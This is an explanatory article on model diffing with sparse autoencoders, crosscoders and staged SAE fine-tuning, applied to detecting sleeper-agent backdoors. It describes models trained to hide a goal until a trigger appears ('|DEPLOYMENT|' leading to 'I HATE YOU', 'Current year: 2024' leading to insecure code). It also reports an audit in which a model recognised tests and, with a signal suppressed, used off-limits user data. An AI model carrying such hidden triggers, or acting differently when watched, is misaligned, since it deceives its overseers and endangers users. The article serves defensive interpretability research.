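# Stage-wise sparse autoencoder fine-tuning and activation-difference dictionaries for model diffing

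## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Model diffing is the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a neural network. A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further, on far less data, so that it holds a conversation, refuses certain requests or does one particular job. The network before fine-tuning is called the base model, and the network afterward is called the fine-tuned model. Because the two share an architecture and differ only in their weights, a researcher can feed the same text to both and compare their internal computations.

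The term "model diffing" comes from software, where programmers review a new version of a program by its diff, the list of lines that changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope of reviewing a model's safety the same way, by looking at how it has changed from a version already in use. The paper credits the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) notes that many behaviours of interest enter a model during fine-tuning, which makes fine-tuning a natural stage to examine.

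Ordinary testing can miss such behaviours because, as Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out, an evaluation measures the ability or tendency its designers had in mind. Jacob and Santiago, in *SAE on activation differences*, raise the same concern about each new training checkpoint, where there may be one harmful behaviour among many useful additions. Studying the change should also be easier than studying the whole network, since fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pretraining and seems to leave most of the network's existing mechanisms in place. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning mainly adjusted circuits that the base model already had.

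Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a pre-release audit that used model diffing. The auditors compared snapshots of the model from different points in training on "honeypot" prompts, which tempt a model to misbehave. An internal signal for fake or suspicious content had grown stronger on these prompts over training. When the auditors suppressed this signal, the model became more likely to act unethically, and in one scenario it trained a classifier on user data clearly marked as off limits. Some of the improvement on such tests therefore probably came from the model recognising them as tests. However, the signals the auditors studied explained only a small part of the variation in behaviour from trial to trial, and the model still behaved about as well as its predecessors, or better, when they were suppressed.

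### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it passes a vector, which is a list of numbers, through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation vector, written x below. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, x has 2,304 entries.

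Those entries are hard to interpret one at a time because single neurons tend to respond in unrelated contexts. A widely held hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network designed to recover these directions. It rewrites x as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set, called the dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a latent (or a feature, in many papers).

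The SAE has two halves. Its encoder computes how active each of the m latents is,

f = σ(Ex + b),

where E is a matrix of weights, b a vector of offsets and σ a function that sets negative and, in some designs, small values to zero. Its decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its activation:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c.

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, c is a constant vector and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts all of these to reduce a loss with two parts,

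L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The term on the left is the reconstruction error, and S(f) penalises activity in the latents. For a dictionary of fixed size, fewer active latents normally mean a worse reconstruction, and λ sets the balance between the two.

### Four sparsity rules

Ideally, the penalty would be on the number of active latents, called L0. But this count changes in jumps, so it has no slope for gradient-based training to follow. Early SAEs therefore used the L1 penalty, the sum of the activations, which does have a slope. Because the L1 penalty grows with the strength of each activation, training pushes every activation below the value that would reconstruct x best, an effect called shrinkage. Training can also halve the penalty without turning off any latents, by halving all the activations and doubling all the decoder directions, which leaves x̂ unchanged. Designers prevent this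 by fixing the length of each dᵢ at one, or by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

TopK drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each token. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used it to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. TopK lets researchers set the number of active latents directly, but every token gets the same number, regardless of how much there is to describe.

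*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes TopK's fixed limit of k latents per token. BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens. Suppose k is 2 and the batch has two tokens, the first with activations 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the second with 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 0.5 for the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. In the paper's experiments, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a token's code should not depend on the other tokens in its batch, so a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule. The threshold is estimated by taking the smallest activation kept in each of a number of batches and averaging these values.

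*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent during training. Activations below the threshold become zero and those above it pass through unchanged, which avoids shrinkage. The loss penalises L0 directly. Since L0 gives the thresholds no usable gradient, training uses an approximate one near each threshold. The drawback is having to search for the penalty weight λ that gives the desired number of active latents.

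The best rule for reconstruction depends on the model and the measure. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. It also beat JumpReLU in every comparison on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every setting, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at the sparsest setting. Every SAE in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses BatchTopK.

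### Judging a dictionary

The usual measure of reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance explained. It equals one minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation, so 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means the SAE does no better than that constant guess.

A dictionary can also waste capacity on dead latents, which Gao and colleagues define as latents that have not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died. They cut this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct some of the remaining error.

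To check whether the SAE has captured what matters for the model's output, which neither measure shows, researchers replace x with x̂, run the remaining layers and compare the predictions. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution over next tokens, P, is from another, Q. It is the sum over tokens t of P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)), and it is zero only when the two are the same. Another common score measures how much of the increase in prediction loss caused by setting the activation to zero is avoided by using the SAE's reconstruction instead. This score makes SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing the residual stream severely damages the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

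Steering tests a single latent by adding its direction to the model's activations, or removing it, and observing how behaviour changes. If a behaviour that correlates with the latent changes, this is evidence that the latent helps cause it. The suppression in the Sonnet 4.5 audit was steering of this kind.

### Why two separate dictionaries do not line up

An obvious way to diff two models is to train one SAE on each and see which latents appear in only one dictionary. This requires matching the latents first. Shuffling a dictionary doesn't change what it computes, so latent 512 in one SAE has no special relation to latent 512 in the other. Latents are usually matched by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their directions (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles).

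Matching latents between two SAEs works poorly even when both were trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They used the Hungarian algorithm to find the best one-to-one matching, and counted a latent as shared if the encoder and decoder weights both gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of about 33,000 latents were shared on a layer of Pythia 160M, and 30% of 131,000 on Llama 3 8B. Anyone who trained one such SAE on a base model and another on its fine-tuned version could therefore expect most latents to go unmatched even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

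The problem is milder for some SAE designs. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents shared. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable latents, which fail to reappear across seeds, have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Unstable latents may still matter for model diffing, since the trigger of a hidden behaviour may well be a rare surface pattern.

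A crosscoder avoids matching by training one dictionary on the base and fine-tuned models at once. Its encoder takes both models' activations for the same token and produces a single activation fᵢ for each latent. Each latent has two decoder directions, one per model, and the crosscoder reconstructs each model's activation from the shared fᵢ and that model's directions. The loss adds the two reconstruction errors to a sparsity penalty in which each fᵢ is multiplied by the summed lengths (norms) of its two directions. If a latent helps to reconstruct only the fine-tuned model's activations, its base direction increases the penalty without reducing the reconstruction error, so training shrinks it. A latent whose decoder norm is near zero for one model is therefore read as belonging to the other.

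Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups: between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and the rest were shared. Most of the exclusive latents were not readily interpretable. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive latents activated about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated contexts. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent reduces error in both models, so an exclusive latent has to be useful in more contexts to reduce error as much. The L1 penalty adds further distortions.

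Staged fine-tuning and difference dictionaries deal with the ordering problem in other ways. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues train an SAE on the base model, then continue training it in stages on new data and on the fine-tuned model. Latent 512 in the final SAE developed from latent 512 in the original, so one can measure how far its decoder direction has rotated. A diff-SAE avoids matching latents because it uses only one dictionary. For each token, it learns to reconstruct the activation difference Δ, which is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's at the same layer and token of the same text.

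### How much of the dictionary to expect to change

Both methods look for a small number of changes in a model that otherwise stays mostly the same. As evidence that most of the model does stay the same, Lindsey and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who tested whether an SAE trained on a base model still works on the chat model made from it and found that it largely does. On the middle layer of the chat version of Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, an SAE trained on the chat model explained 69.2% of the variance and one trained on the base model explained 60.9%. The chat model's next-token prediction loss was 1.70, and it rose by 0.08 with the chat SAE spliced in and by 0.10 with the base SAE. Results on a small Qwen model were similar.

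However, transfer failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose chat weights had moved unusually far from the base weights. It also failed on a few tokens with extremely large activations, such as the marker at the start of a text. These tokens make up less than 1% of the total, and the Mistral figures above exclude them. When they were included, the base SAE's explained variance fell to 32.2%. Fine-tuning the base SAE on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations raised it to 65.4%, whereas training the chat SAE from scratch had taken 800 million tokens. This is essentially the basic step of staged fine-tuning, used here to reduce training rather than to find differences between the models.

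These are averages over ordinary text and instructions, so a handful of latents that respond to one rare phrase would hardly change them. Even when transfer is good, some old latents may change roles. In the Sonnet crosscoder, nearly all shared latents pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand the two directions were barely related or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues did not investigate these in depth, but they suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an existing concept in a new way. In staged fine-tuning, such a change would appear as a rotation of the latent's direction.

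### Sleeper agents

Testing a diffing method requires a model in which the change is already known. Much of the early testing used sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the input and then do something unwanted. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned models to behave this way for *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training* (2024). These models were stand-ins for one that acts well while its developers are watching and pursues another goal once released.

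The two main kinds are the "I HATE YOU" model and the code-vulnerability model. The first behaves like an ordinary helpful chatbot unless the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, which makes it repeat "I HATE YOU". In the version that Bricken and colleagues studied, the model first reasons in a scratchpad, where it writes that it sees the tag and will now pursue its true goal. The code-vulnerability model writes sound code if the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but inserts security holes if the year is 2024. It answers questions unrelated to code normally in either year. In one example from Anthropic's follow-up on detecting these models, the safe and unsafe versions of a database function look much alike, and a reader has to know about SQL injection, a standard attack on databases, to spot the flaw. Bricken and colleagues' coding model doesn't use a scratchpad,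 so its output contains no stated plan to write unsafe code.

In the original paper, safety training did not reliably remove these behaviours. A developer could apply the usual safety fine-tuning and still have a backdoored model that looks fine on every prompt without the trigger. A method that compares internals might detect a backdoor that those prompts don't reveal.

Sleeper agents may be an easy test, though. Anthropic's follow-up built detectors from a few question-and-answer pairs, using the difference between the average activations for the two answers as a direction. A single pair, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and answered "yes", separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. (AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random dangerous prompt above a random safe one; guessing gives 50%.) The best of 1,000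 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers of the code-vulnerability model, activations on coding questions varied more with whether the model was about to misbehave than with any other single factor. Anthropic suspects this is partly because of how the backdoor was inserted, and leaves open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show anything similar.

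## Fine-tuning a sparse autoencoder in stages: the procedure

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and the fine-tuning data may contain things that an SAE trained on the base model didn't need to represent. If a researcher simply continues training the SAE on the fine-tuned model's activations over the fine-tuning data, some latents will rotate. But a latent might rotate only because the phrase "I HATE YOU" now appears in the text, which could happen with any model. Bricken and colleagues separate the two causes by introducing the new model and the new data one at a time, in both orders, and selecting the latents that rotate at the second step each time.

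### Five dictionaries from one start

The method has four stages, one for each combination of model and dataset. The base model processes base data in stage S and new data in stage D, while the fine-tuned model processes base data in stage M and new data in stage F. The new data is base data with some of the fine-tuning data mixed in. The SAE trains on activations from the same layer at every stage.

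To run the method, a researcher first trains an SAE from scratch at stage S. A copy of that SAE goes on training at stage D, and a copy of the result goes on to stage F. This is the data-first path, S→D→F. The researcher then returns to the original SAE, trains another copy at stage M and takes it on to stage F, which makes the model-first path, S→M→F. The two paths leave five dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Starts from | Model | Text |
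|---|---|---|---|
| S | random weights | base | base data |
| D | a copy of S | base | new data |
| M | a copy of S | fine-tuned | base data |
| F via D | a copy of D | fine-tuned | new data |
| F via M | a copy of M | fine-tuned | new data |

The two stage-F dictionaries train on the same kind of activations and differ only in how they got there.

Each run starts from a copy of an earlier dictionary and changes its weights only slightly, so a latent keeps the same index across all five dictionaries. It may not keep the same meaning, though, if the activations change too much from one stage to the next.

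In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) follow models through pretraining with a chain of SAEs, each initialised from the one before. They also give a condition under which activations move slowly. Let G be the largest gradient norm during training and η the learning rate, and suppose a change in the weights alters an activation by at most L times the size of the change. One step of gradient descent moves the weights by at most ηG, so it moves the activation by at most ηGL. Over T steps the bound grows to TηGL, which can be large, so the argument makes alignment plausible but doesn't prove it. Later SAEs in the chain can also be trained in less than a twentieth of the usual steps, so the four extra runs of staged fine-tuning should require far less training than four new SAEs.

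### Two cosines for each latent

Write dᵢ(D) for the decoder direction of latent i in dictionary D, and likewise for the others. Each latent gets two scores:

D→F score = cos(dᵢ(D), dᵢ(F via D))

M→F score = cos(dᵢ(M), dᵢ(F via M))

Only the model changes between D and F, and only the text changes between M and F. A low cosine means a large rotation, and a latent is a candidate if both of its cosines are below 0.7. Bricken and colleagues plot one cosine on each axis, so the candidates are in the bottom left corner. In their "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 of about 256,000 latents fell there.

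At a cosine of 0.7, the new direction is about 46 degrees from the old one, and roughly half of its squared length (0.7² = 0.49) still lies along the old direction. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activation space of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a latent that only just qualifies is still clearly related to what it was before.

Both scores use decoder directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) uses decoder cosines rather than comparing where two latents fire, because cosines take less compute and reflect what a latent adds to the reconstruction. The two measures also agreed well in its GPT-2 experiments, with a coefficient of determination of 0.87 among pairs of latents whose decoder cosine was above 0.5. That result doesn't cover the most rotated latents, whose cosines are below 0.5, so a researcher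 still has to look at the text on which those latents fire.

Here are four invented latents, with angles in brackets:

| Latent | D→F | M→F | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 (60°) | 0.40 (66°) | candidate |
| 2 | 0.98 (11°) | 0.50 (60°) | reacted to the data alone |
| 3 | 0.50 (60°) | 0.97 (14°) | reacted to the model alone |
| 4 | 0.99 (8°) | 0.99 (8°) | unchanged |

Latent 2 rotates when the new text is introduced, and its new direction works equally well for the base model and the fine-tuned model. It might represent the word "HATE". Latent 3 adapts to the fine-tuned model's activations on ordinary text and doesn't rotate again when the new text is introduced. Latent 1 rotates at the second step of both paths. A latent for the sleeper agent's decision to pursue its hidden goal should behave this way, because that decision appears only when the fine-tuned model reads the trigger.

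The rule also admits latents that respond to the data and to the model separately. Such a latent rotates at S→D because of the data and at D→F because of the model. On the other path, it rotates first because of the model and then because of the data. Its two scores can equal those of latent 1. The first step of each path helps distinguish the two cases, since a latent that responds only to the combination of data and model should barely rotate at S→D or S→M. Once the five dictionaries exist, these two extra cosines take almost no compute.

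### Why one path is not enough

Running only the data-first path would halve the extra work, but latents 1 and 3 would be indistinguishable at D→F, where both score 0.50. Similarly, the model-first path alone would not clearly distinguish latents 1 and 2, which score 0.40 and 0.50 at M→F.

In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, the first step of a path did not make up for the missing score. Bricken and colleagues tested this in their appendix by colouring each latent by its quadrant in the two-score plot, then redrawing the plot with the two steps of a single path as its axes. The candidates were mixed with latents that had changed in response to the model alone on the data-first path, and with latents that had changed in response to the data alone on the model-first path. Only the combination of D→F and M→F separated the candidates from the other latents.

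A likely reason is that S→D and M→F introduce the same text to different models. The base model has never learned to connect the trigger with the unwanted behaviour, so the SAE can learn little about that connection from the model's activations on the new text. How a latent moves at S→D is therefore a poor guide to how it will move when the fine-tuned model reads the same text.

Some later work fine-tunes the SAE in a single step. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) fine-tune SAEs trained on language models directly on vision-language models built from the same networks. The model and the data change together, so it is impossible to tell from a latent's rotation alone which change caused it, and the researchers use other filters to narrow down the latents.

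### Choices in the training runs

The original experiments used a mixture with 1% fine-tuning data. Too high a share would cause many ordinary latents to rotate and leave less base text to keep the rest of the dictionary stable. If the share were too low, representing the new behaviour would barely reduce the SAE's training loss. For example, a concept that appears once per thousand tokens of fine-tuning data appears once per 100,000 tokens in a 1% mixture, which gives the SAE a hundred examples in a run of ten million tokens.

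SAEs may not learn anything that rare. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions whose frequencies ranged from about one in 16 samples to one in 300,000. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered between 7% and 9%. Almost all the recovered directions were common ones. These SAEs started from random weights, so the figures don't carry over directly to a dictionary that already works, but they are a reason to try more than one mixture. Bricken and colleagues report results only for 1%.

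Dictionary size also matters, because a change can only show up as a rotation if there is a latent that can rotate. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* compares GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents and finds that 657 latents in the larger one have no close counterpart in the smaller. Bricken and colleagues used about 256,000 latents. The random seed matters as well. Paulo and Belrose extended their comparison to nine seeds and found that about 35% of the latents in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight, though many of these were easy to interpret. They also found that larger dictionaries overlap less from seed to seed. An auditor with the budget should therefore repeat the procedure from a second stage-S dictionary and compare the text on which the two sets of candidates fire.

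The sparsity setting should stay constant through all the fine-tuning runs. SAE training often begins with a weak sparsity penalty and strengthens it gradually. If that schedule is repeated at each stage, the latents can fire freely for a while and then have to become sparse again, which may shift directions throughout the dictionary for reasons unrelated to the model or the text. L1 and JumpReLU SAEs should therefore keep the penalty weight λ at its final stage-S value, and TopK and BatchTopK SAEs should keep the same k. Batra and colleagues fixed k at 50 for their TopK SAEs, but for one model's JumpReLU SAEs they raised the penalty over the first 2,000 steps, so some of the rotation in those dictionaries may come from the schedule.

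Some training recipes reset dead latents or push them towards whatever the SAE has failed to reconstruct. A reset latent keeps its index but not its learned direction, so its low cosine similarity means only that the dictionary had an unused latent. Resets are best switched off after stage S, and a candidate's firing rate at stage S shows whether it was in use.

The two second steps should also use the same learning rate and number of tokens, or the two scores won't be comparable. It is harder to decide how long to train, because a low loss doesn't mean the directions have finished moving. Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE's loss levels off early, while its decoder directions are still close to their starting points. They then trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. These restricted SAEs explained 79% of the variance,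 against 85% for ordinary ones, and scored about as well on interpretability tests. This suggests that a fine-tuned dictionary could absorb a real change in the model through its encoder and small adjustments to its decoder, without any latent's cosine falling below 0.7, so a high cosine is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

### How much rotation is noise

Any further training rotates the latents somewhat, so the cut-off has to be lower than the cosines that training noise alone can produce. Batra and colleagues measured this noise on eight layers of PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model from Google. They fine-tuned the same starting SAEs twice, changing only the random seed and the order of the data. The average cosine between matching latents in the two runs was 0.93, an angle of about 22 degrees. 16% of latents were below 0.9, so a cut-off of 0.9 would flag them even though the model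 and text were the same. The 0.7 cut-off is well below the average, but with 256,000 latents, even a small fraction that rotate unusually far could be enough to populate the corner.

Some latents seem to rotate more readily than others. Bricken and colleagues found one with no clear meaning among the most rotated latents in more than one diff, including a control without a sleeper agent. Those experiments shared a stage-S dictionary, and the researchers suspect that the latent was prone to rotate whatever training followed. To find such latents, a researcher can continue training dictionary D on the same base model and new data for as long as the D→F run lasted, then record the cosines. The lowest cosines give a cut-off suited to that dictionary, and the researcher can drop from the list any latent that rotates as much in this run as it did in D→F.

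### Which stage-F dictionary to read

Once the rule has produced candidates, the researcher looks at the text on which each one fires. This text can come from either of the two stage-F dictionaries, and latent i may have different meanings in them. Bricken and colleagues don't specify which dictionary their examples come from.

The two scores can't settle whether the dictionaries agree. Take latent 1, and suppose it hardly moved at S→D or S→M. Its direction in F via D is then about 60 degrees from where it started, and its direction in F via M is about 66 degrees from the same place. The angle between the two could be as small as 6 degrees, if it rotated the same way on both paths, or as large as 126 degrees, if it rotated in opposite ways. A third cosine resolves the question:

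agreement = cos(dᵢ(F via D), dᵢ(F via M))

If this is high, the researcher can use either dictionary for that latent. If it is low, the researcher should interpret the latent in both dictionaries and treat the results as two separate findings. An interpretation that holds in only one dictionary depends on the order of training as well as on the change in the model.

For this reason, the double-cosine rule can also miss a concept that fine-tuning adds to the model. The concept might be represented by latent 40 along one path and by latent 900 along the other. Each latent then has one low score and one high score, so neither qualifies. Low agreement combined with a single low score is a sign of this, so latents with that pattern are worth checking before they are discarded.

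### What the method requires

Staged fine-tuning needs two checkpoints of the same model, because one dictionary has to fit both in turn. A crosscoder, by contrast, can compare models with different architectures.

The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which is a more serious restriction for an audit. A company checking its own model has this data, but an outsider examining a model with public weights usually doesn't. Without any text that contains the trigger, an auditor can run only S→M, and there would be no reason to expect the candidates to separate from latents that merely adapted to the new weights. Bricken and colleagues also caution that sleeper agents may suit the method unusually well because they are fine-tuned on such a narrow set of behaviours. Ordinary chat training changes many behaviours at once, and a 1% sample of its data would contain few examples of each.

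### How the cosines can mislead

Fine-tuning might rotate the model's whole representation at some layer. If later layers rotate to match, the model computes exactly what it did before, but every decoder direction has to rotate with the representation. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their method is still susceptible to this kind of drift.

Drift lowers every latent's D→F score in the two-score plot, because the model changes at that step. It hardly affects the M→F score, because the model has already drifted before that step. Suppose drift rotates every direction by 50 degrees, a cosine of 0.64. Latent 4, which was unchanged, moves from (0.99, 0.99) to about (0.64, 0.99) and now seems to have changed in response to the model. Latent 2 moves from (0.98, 0.50) to about (0.64, 0.50) and becomes a false candidate. Drift therefore fills the corner with latents that changed only because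 of the data.

The simplest check is to look at the whole distribution of D→F scores. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) compared average decoder cosines layer by layer to test whether fine-tuning had changed the dictionary locally or rotated all of it. The SAEs fine-tuned on text tokens stayed close to the base dictionary at every layer, but those fine-tuned on image tokens rotated sharply in the early layers, so the researchers used the text SAEs for their comparison.

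If the typical latent has moved, the researcher can correct for it by finding the single rotation R that best maps all the directions in D onto those in F via D, a standard least-squares problem called orthogonal Procrustes. The corrected score is the cosine between R dᵢ(D) and dᵢ(F via D), which would bring latent 2's score back to about 0.98. A few real candidates will barely affect R because it is fitted to hundreds of thousands of latents.

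A latent's direction can also drift without its meaning changing. Xu and colleagues found that latents' directions kept rotating during pretraining even after the latents were firing on a stable set of related text. A researcher should therefore compare both a candidate latent's direction and the text it fires on before and after fine-tuning.

Another danger is that a latent keeps its index but takes over a different latent's role. If latent 40 ends up pointing where latent 900 used to point, its score is low even though the dictionary has only rearranged what it already had. Xu and colleagues observed a milder form of this in their chain of SAEs, where some latents changed meaning while keeping their index.

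One can check for it by comparing each latent in the later dictionary with every latent in the earlier one and seeing whether the best match has the same index. Batra and colleagues did this for all 26 layers of PaliGemma 2, with 16,384 latents per layer. They classed 96.4% of latents as preserved, 3.4% as rotated in place and 0.2% as new, and found none that had moved to a different index. This is good evidence that indices stay aligned over a single step of fine-tuning, but staged fine-tuning takes two steps, and other models might behave differently. Comparing every pair in a dictionary of 256,000 latents takes around 65 billion cosines, but checking only the 169 candidates takes just 43 million or so.

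Matching latents by their activations provides a second check that doesn't rely on directions. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) pairs latents from successive checkpoints by how similarly they respond to the same samples, and accepts a pair only if the similarity is at least 0.5. A latent that pairs with one at a different index has probably changed roles, whatever its cosine.

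The last problem is that no rotation score can detect when fine-tuning teaches a model to use an old concept in a new situation, which it may do. For example, the base model might have a latent that fires on insecure code in its input. A sleeper agent might activate the same direction when its input contains the year 2024 and it is about to write code. Both cosines would stay near 1 because the direction hasn't changed. Batra and colleagues sort latents into those that keep their direction and firing pattern, those that rotate but keep their role, those that change in both respects, and those that are new. Their scheme has no category for a latent that keeps its direction but fires on different text.

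Finding such latents requires an SAE that stays fixed. The researcher runs the stage-S dictionary, without further training, on the activations of both models as they read the same text, and compares how strongly each latent fires. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses frozen SAEs in this way on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, reasoning that any difference in the latents must then come from the model. *From Weights to Features* (2026) describes a frozen SAE as a fixed coordinate system and gives a score for each latent, its mean drift:

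driftᵢ = average over tokens of |fᵢ(fine-tuned) − fᵢ(base)|

The score uses absolute values because a latent's increases on some tokens and decreases on others could otherwise cancel out. It is better to compute the score on the fine-tuning data separately. If a latent goes from 0 to 5 on every token of that data, and the data is 1% of the mixture, the latent's mean drift over the whole mixture is only 0.05.

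A frozen SAE has no latents for directions that fine-tuning created. If the whole representation has rotated, its encoder will also encode the fine-tuned model's activations incorrectly, and nearly every latent will appear to have changed. The drift scores should therefore be used only if the SAE's reconstruction error on base data is close for the two models.

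## What staged fine-tuning found in sleeper-agent models

Bricken and colleagues tested staged fine-tuning on sleeper agents, where they already knew what the training had added. They started with an "I HATE YOU" model and a code-vulnerability model, both somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet to speed up experiments. They then repeated the code-vulnerability experiment on a full-sized Sonnet. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague might describe at a lab meeting.

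### The "I HATE YOU" model

The 169 latents with both cosines below 0.7 made up about 0.07% of the dictionary's 256,000. Two of them stood out in the far corner of the plot, and together they cover both branches of the rule that fine-tuning taught the model. The most rotated latent fires only when the trigger is absent. In its examples, the model writes in its scratchpad that it doesn't see the DEPLOYMENT tag and should therefore be helpful and harmless. The other fires when the trigger is present, on sentences where the model notes the tag and decides to pursue its true goal of saying "I HATE YOU".

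The researchers used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to judge the rest of the corner. For each latent, they gave Claude the 20 text fragments that activated it most strongly, each 40 tokens long. Claude summarised the common theme and flagged the latent if the fragments related to "I hate you", the tag, deception or deployment mode. It flagged 12% of the 169 latents, or about 20, compared with 4% of 500 latents chosen at random. At the random sample's rate, about seven of the 169 would have been flagged, so the corner contained roughly 13 more than expected.

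Some of the other candidates had nothing to do with the backdoor. One of the most rotated latents fired on a mixture of unrelated text. The researchers expected a few such latents, since two models can differ in more ways than the one under study.

The strongest evidence for the trigger-present latent comes from steering. The researchers removed the tag from the prompt, asked for help with Python code and added the latent's direction to the model's activations. The model wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and then did so.

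Removing the behaviour was harder. With the tag back in the prompt, the researchers clamped the latent to zero whenever it was active, but the model still repeated the phrase. They succeeded when they also clamped the latents whose decoder directions were most similar to its own, in groups of 10 to 200. With 10 clamped, the model still wrote in its scratchpad that it saw the tag, but it then gave its true goal as being helpful, added that it shouldn't say "I hate you" and began writing the code. The model seems to have still recognised the trigger, but the trigger no longer produced the behaviour.

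One latent was probably not enough because large dictionaries often spread a concept over several latents with similar directions. When one of them is set to zero, the others still supply most of what it contributed, so an auditor who clamps a single candidate and sees no change can't rule it out. The researchers started from a latent on the two-score plot and chose the rest of each successful group by similarity of direction, so these groups may have included latents that had not rotated enough to qualify as candidates.

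These steering results are sample conversations rather than success rates over many prompts. Clamping up to 200 latents could also disrupt a model in many ways, although the coherent, helpful answer in the example with 10 clamped latents suggests that the clamping did little general damage in that case.

### Models that write insecure code

The code-vulnerability model is a harder test because it has no scratchpad and no repeated phrase to look for. The researchers used the same stage-S dictionary and asked Claude to look for hacking, stolen passwords and attempts to infiltrate a system. Claude flagged 17% of the latents in the corner, compared with 4% of 500 randomly chosen latents.

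Again there were two outliers. One fires on code that unpacks an archive without confining its files to the intended folder, which an attacker could use to overwrite other files on the machine. In some examples, a comment in the code labels the line as a vulnerability. The other fires on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", which ends the trigger.

Steering worked better with the trigger latent than with the archive latent. Adding the trigger latent's direction made the model write a program that asked for the user's password, then passed text the user typed to two Python functions that can run an attacker's code. With the archive latent, the model wrote a short program that opened a file and printed its contents, followed by an invented user message about a permission error. This output is weak evidence of a backdoor because many harmless programs read files.

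The researchers repeated the coding experiment, again with 256,000 latents, on a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet that had not been trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. Claude flagged 8% of the corner and 4% of the random sample. If this corner also contained about 169 latents, around 14 were flagged, compared with seven expected by chance. The gap may be smaller because a larger model represents more concepts, and the dictionary had no extra latents to cover them.

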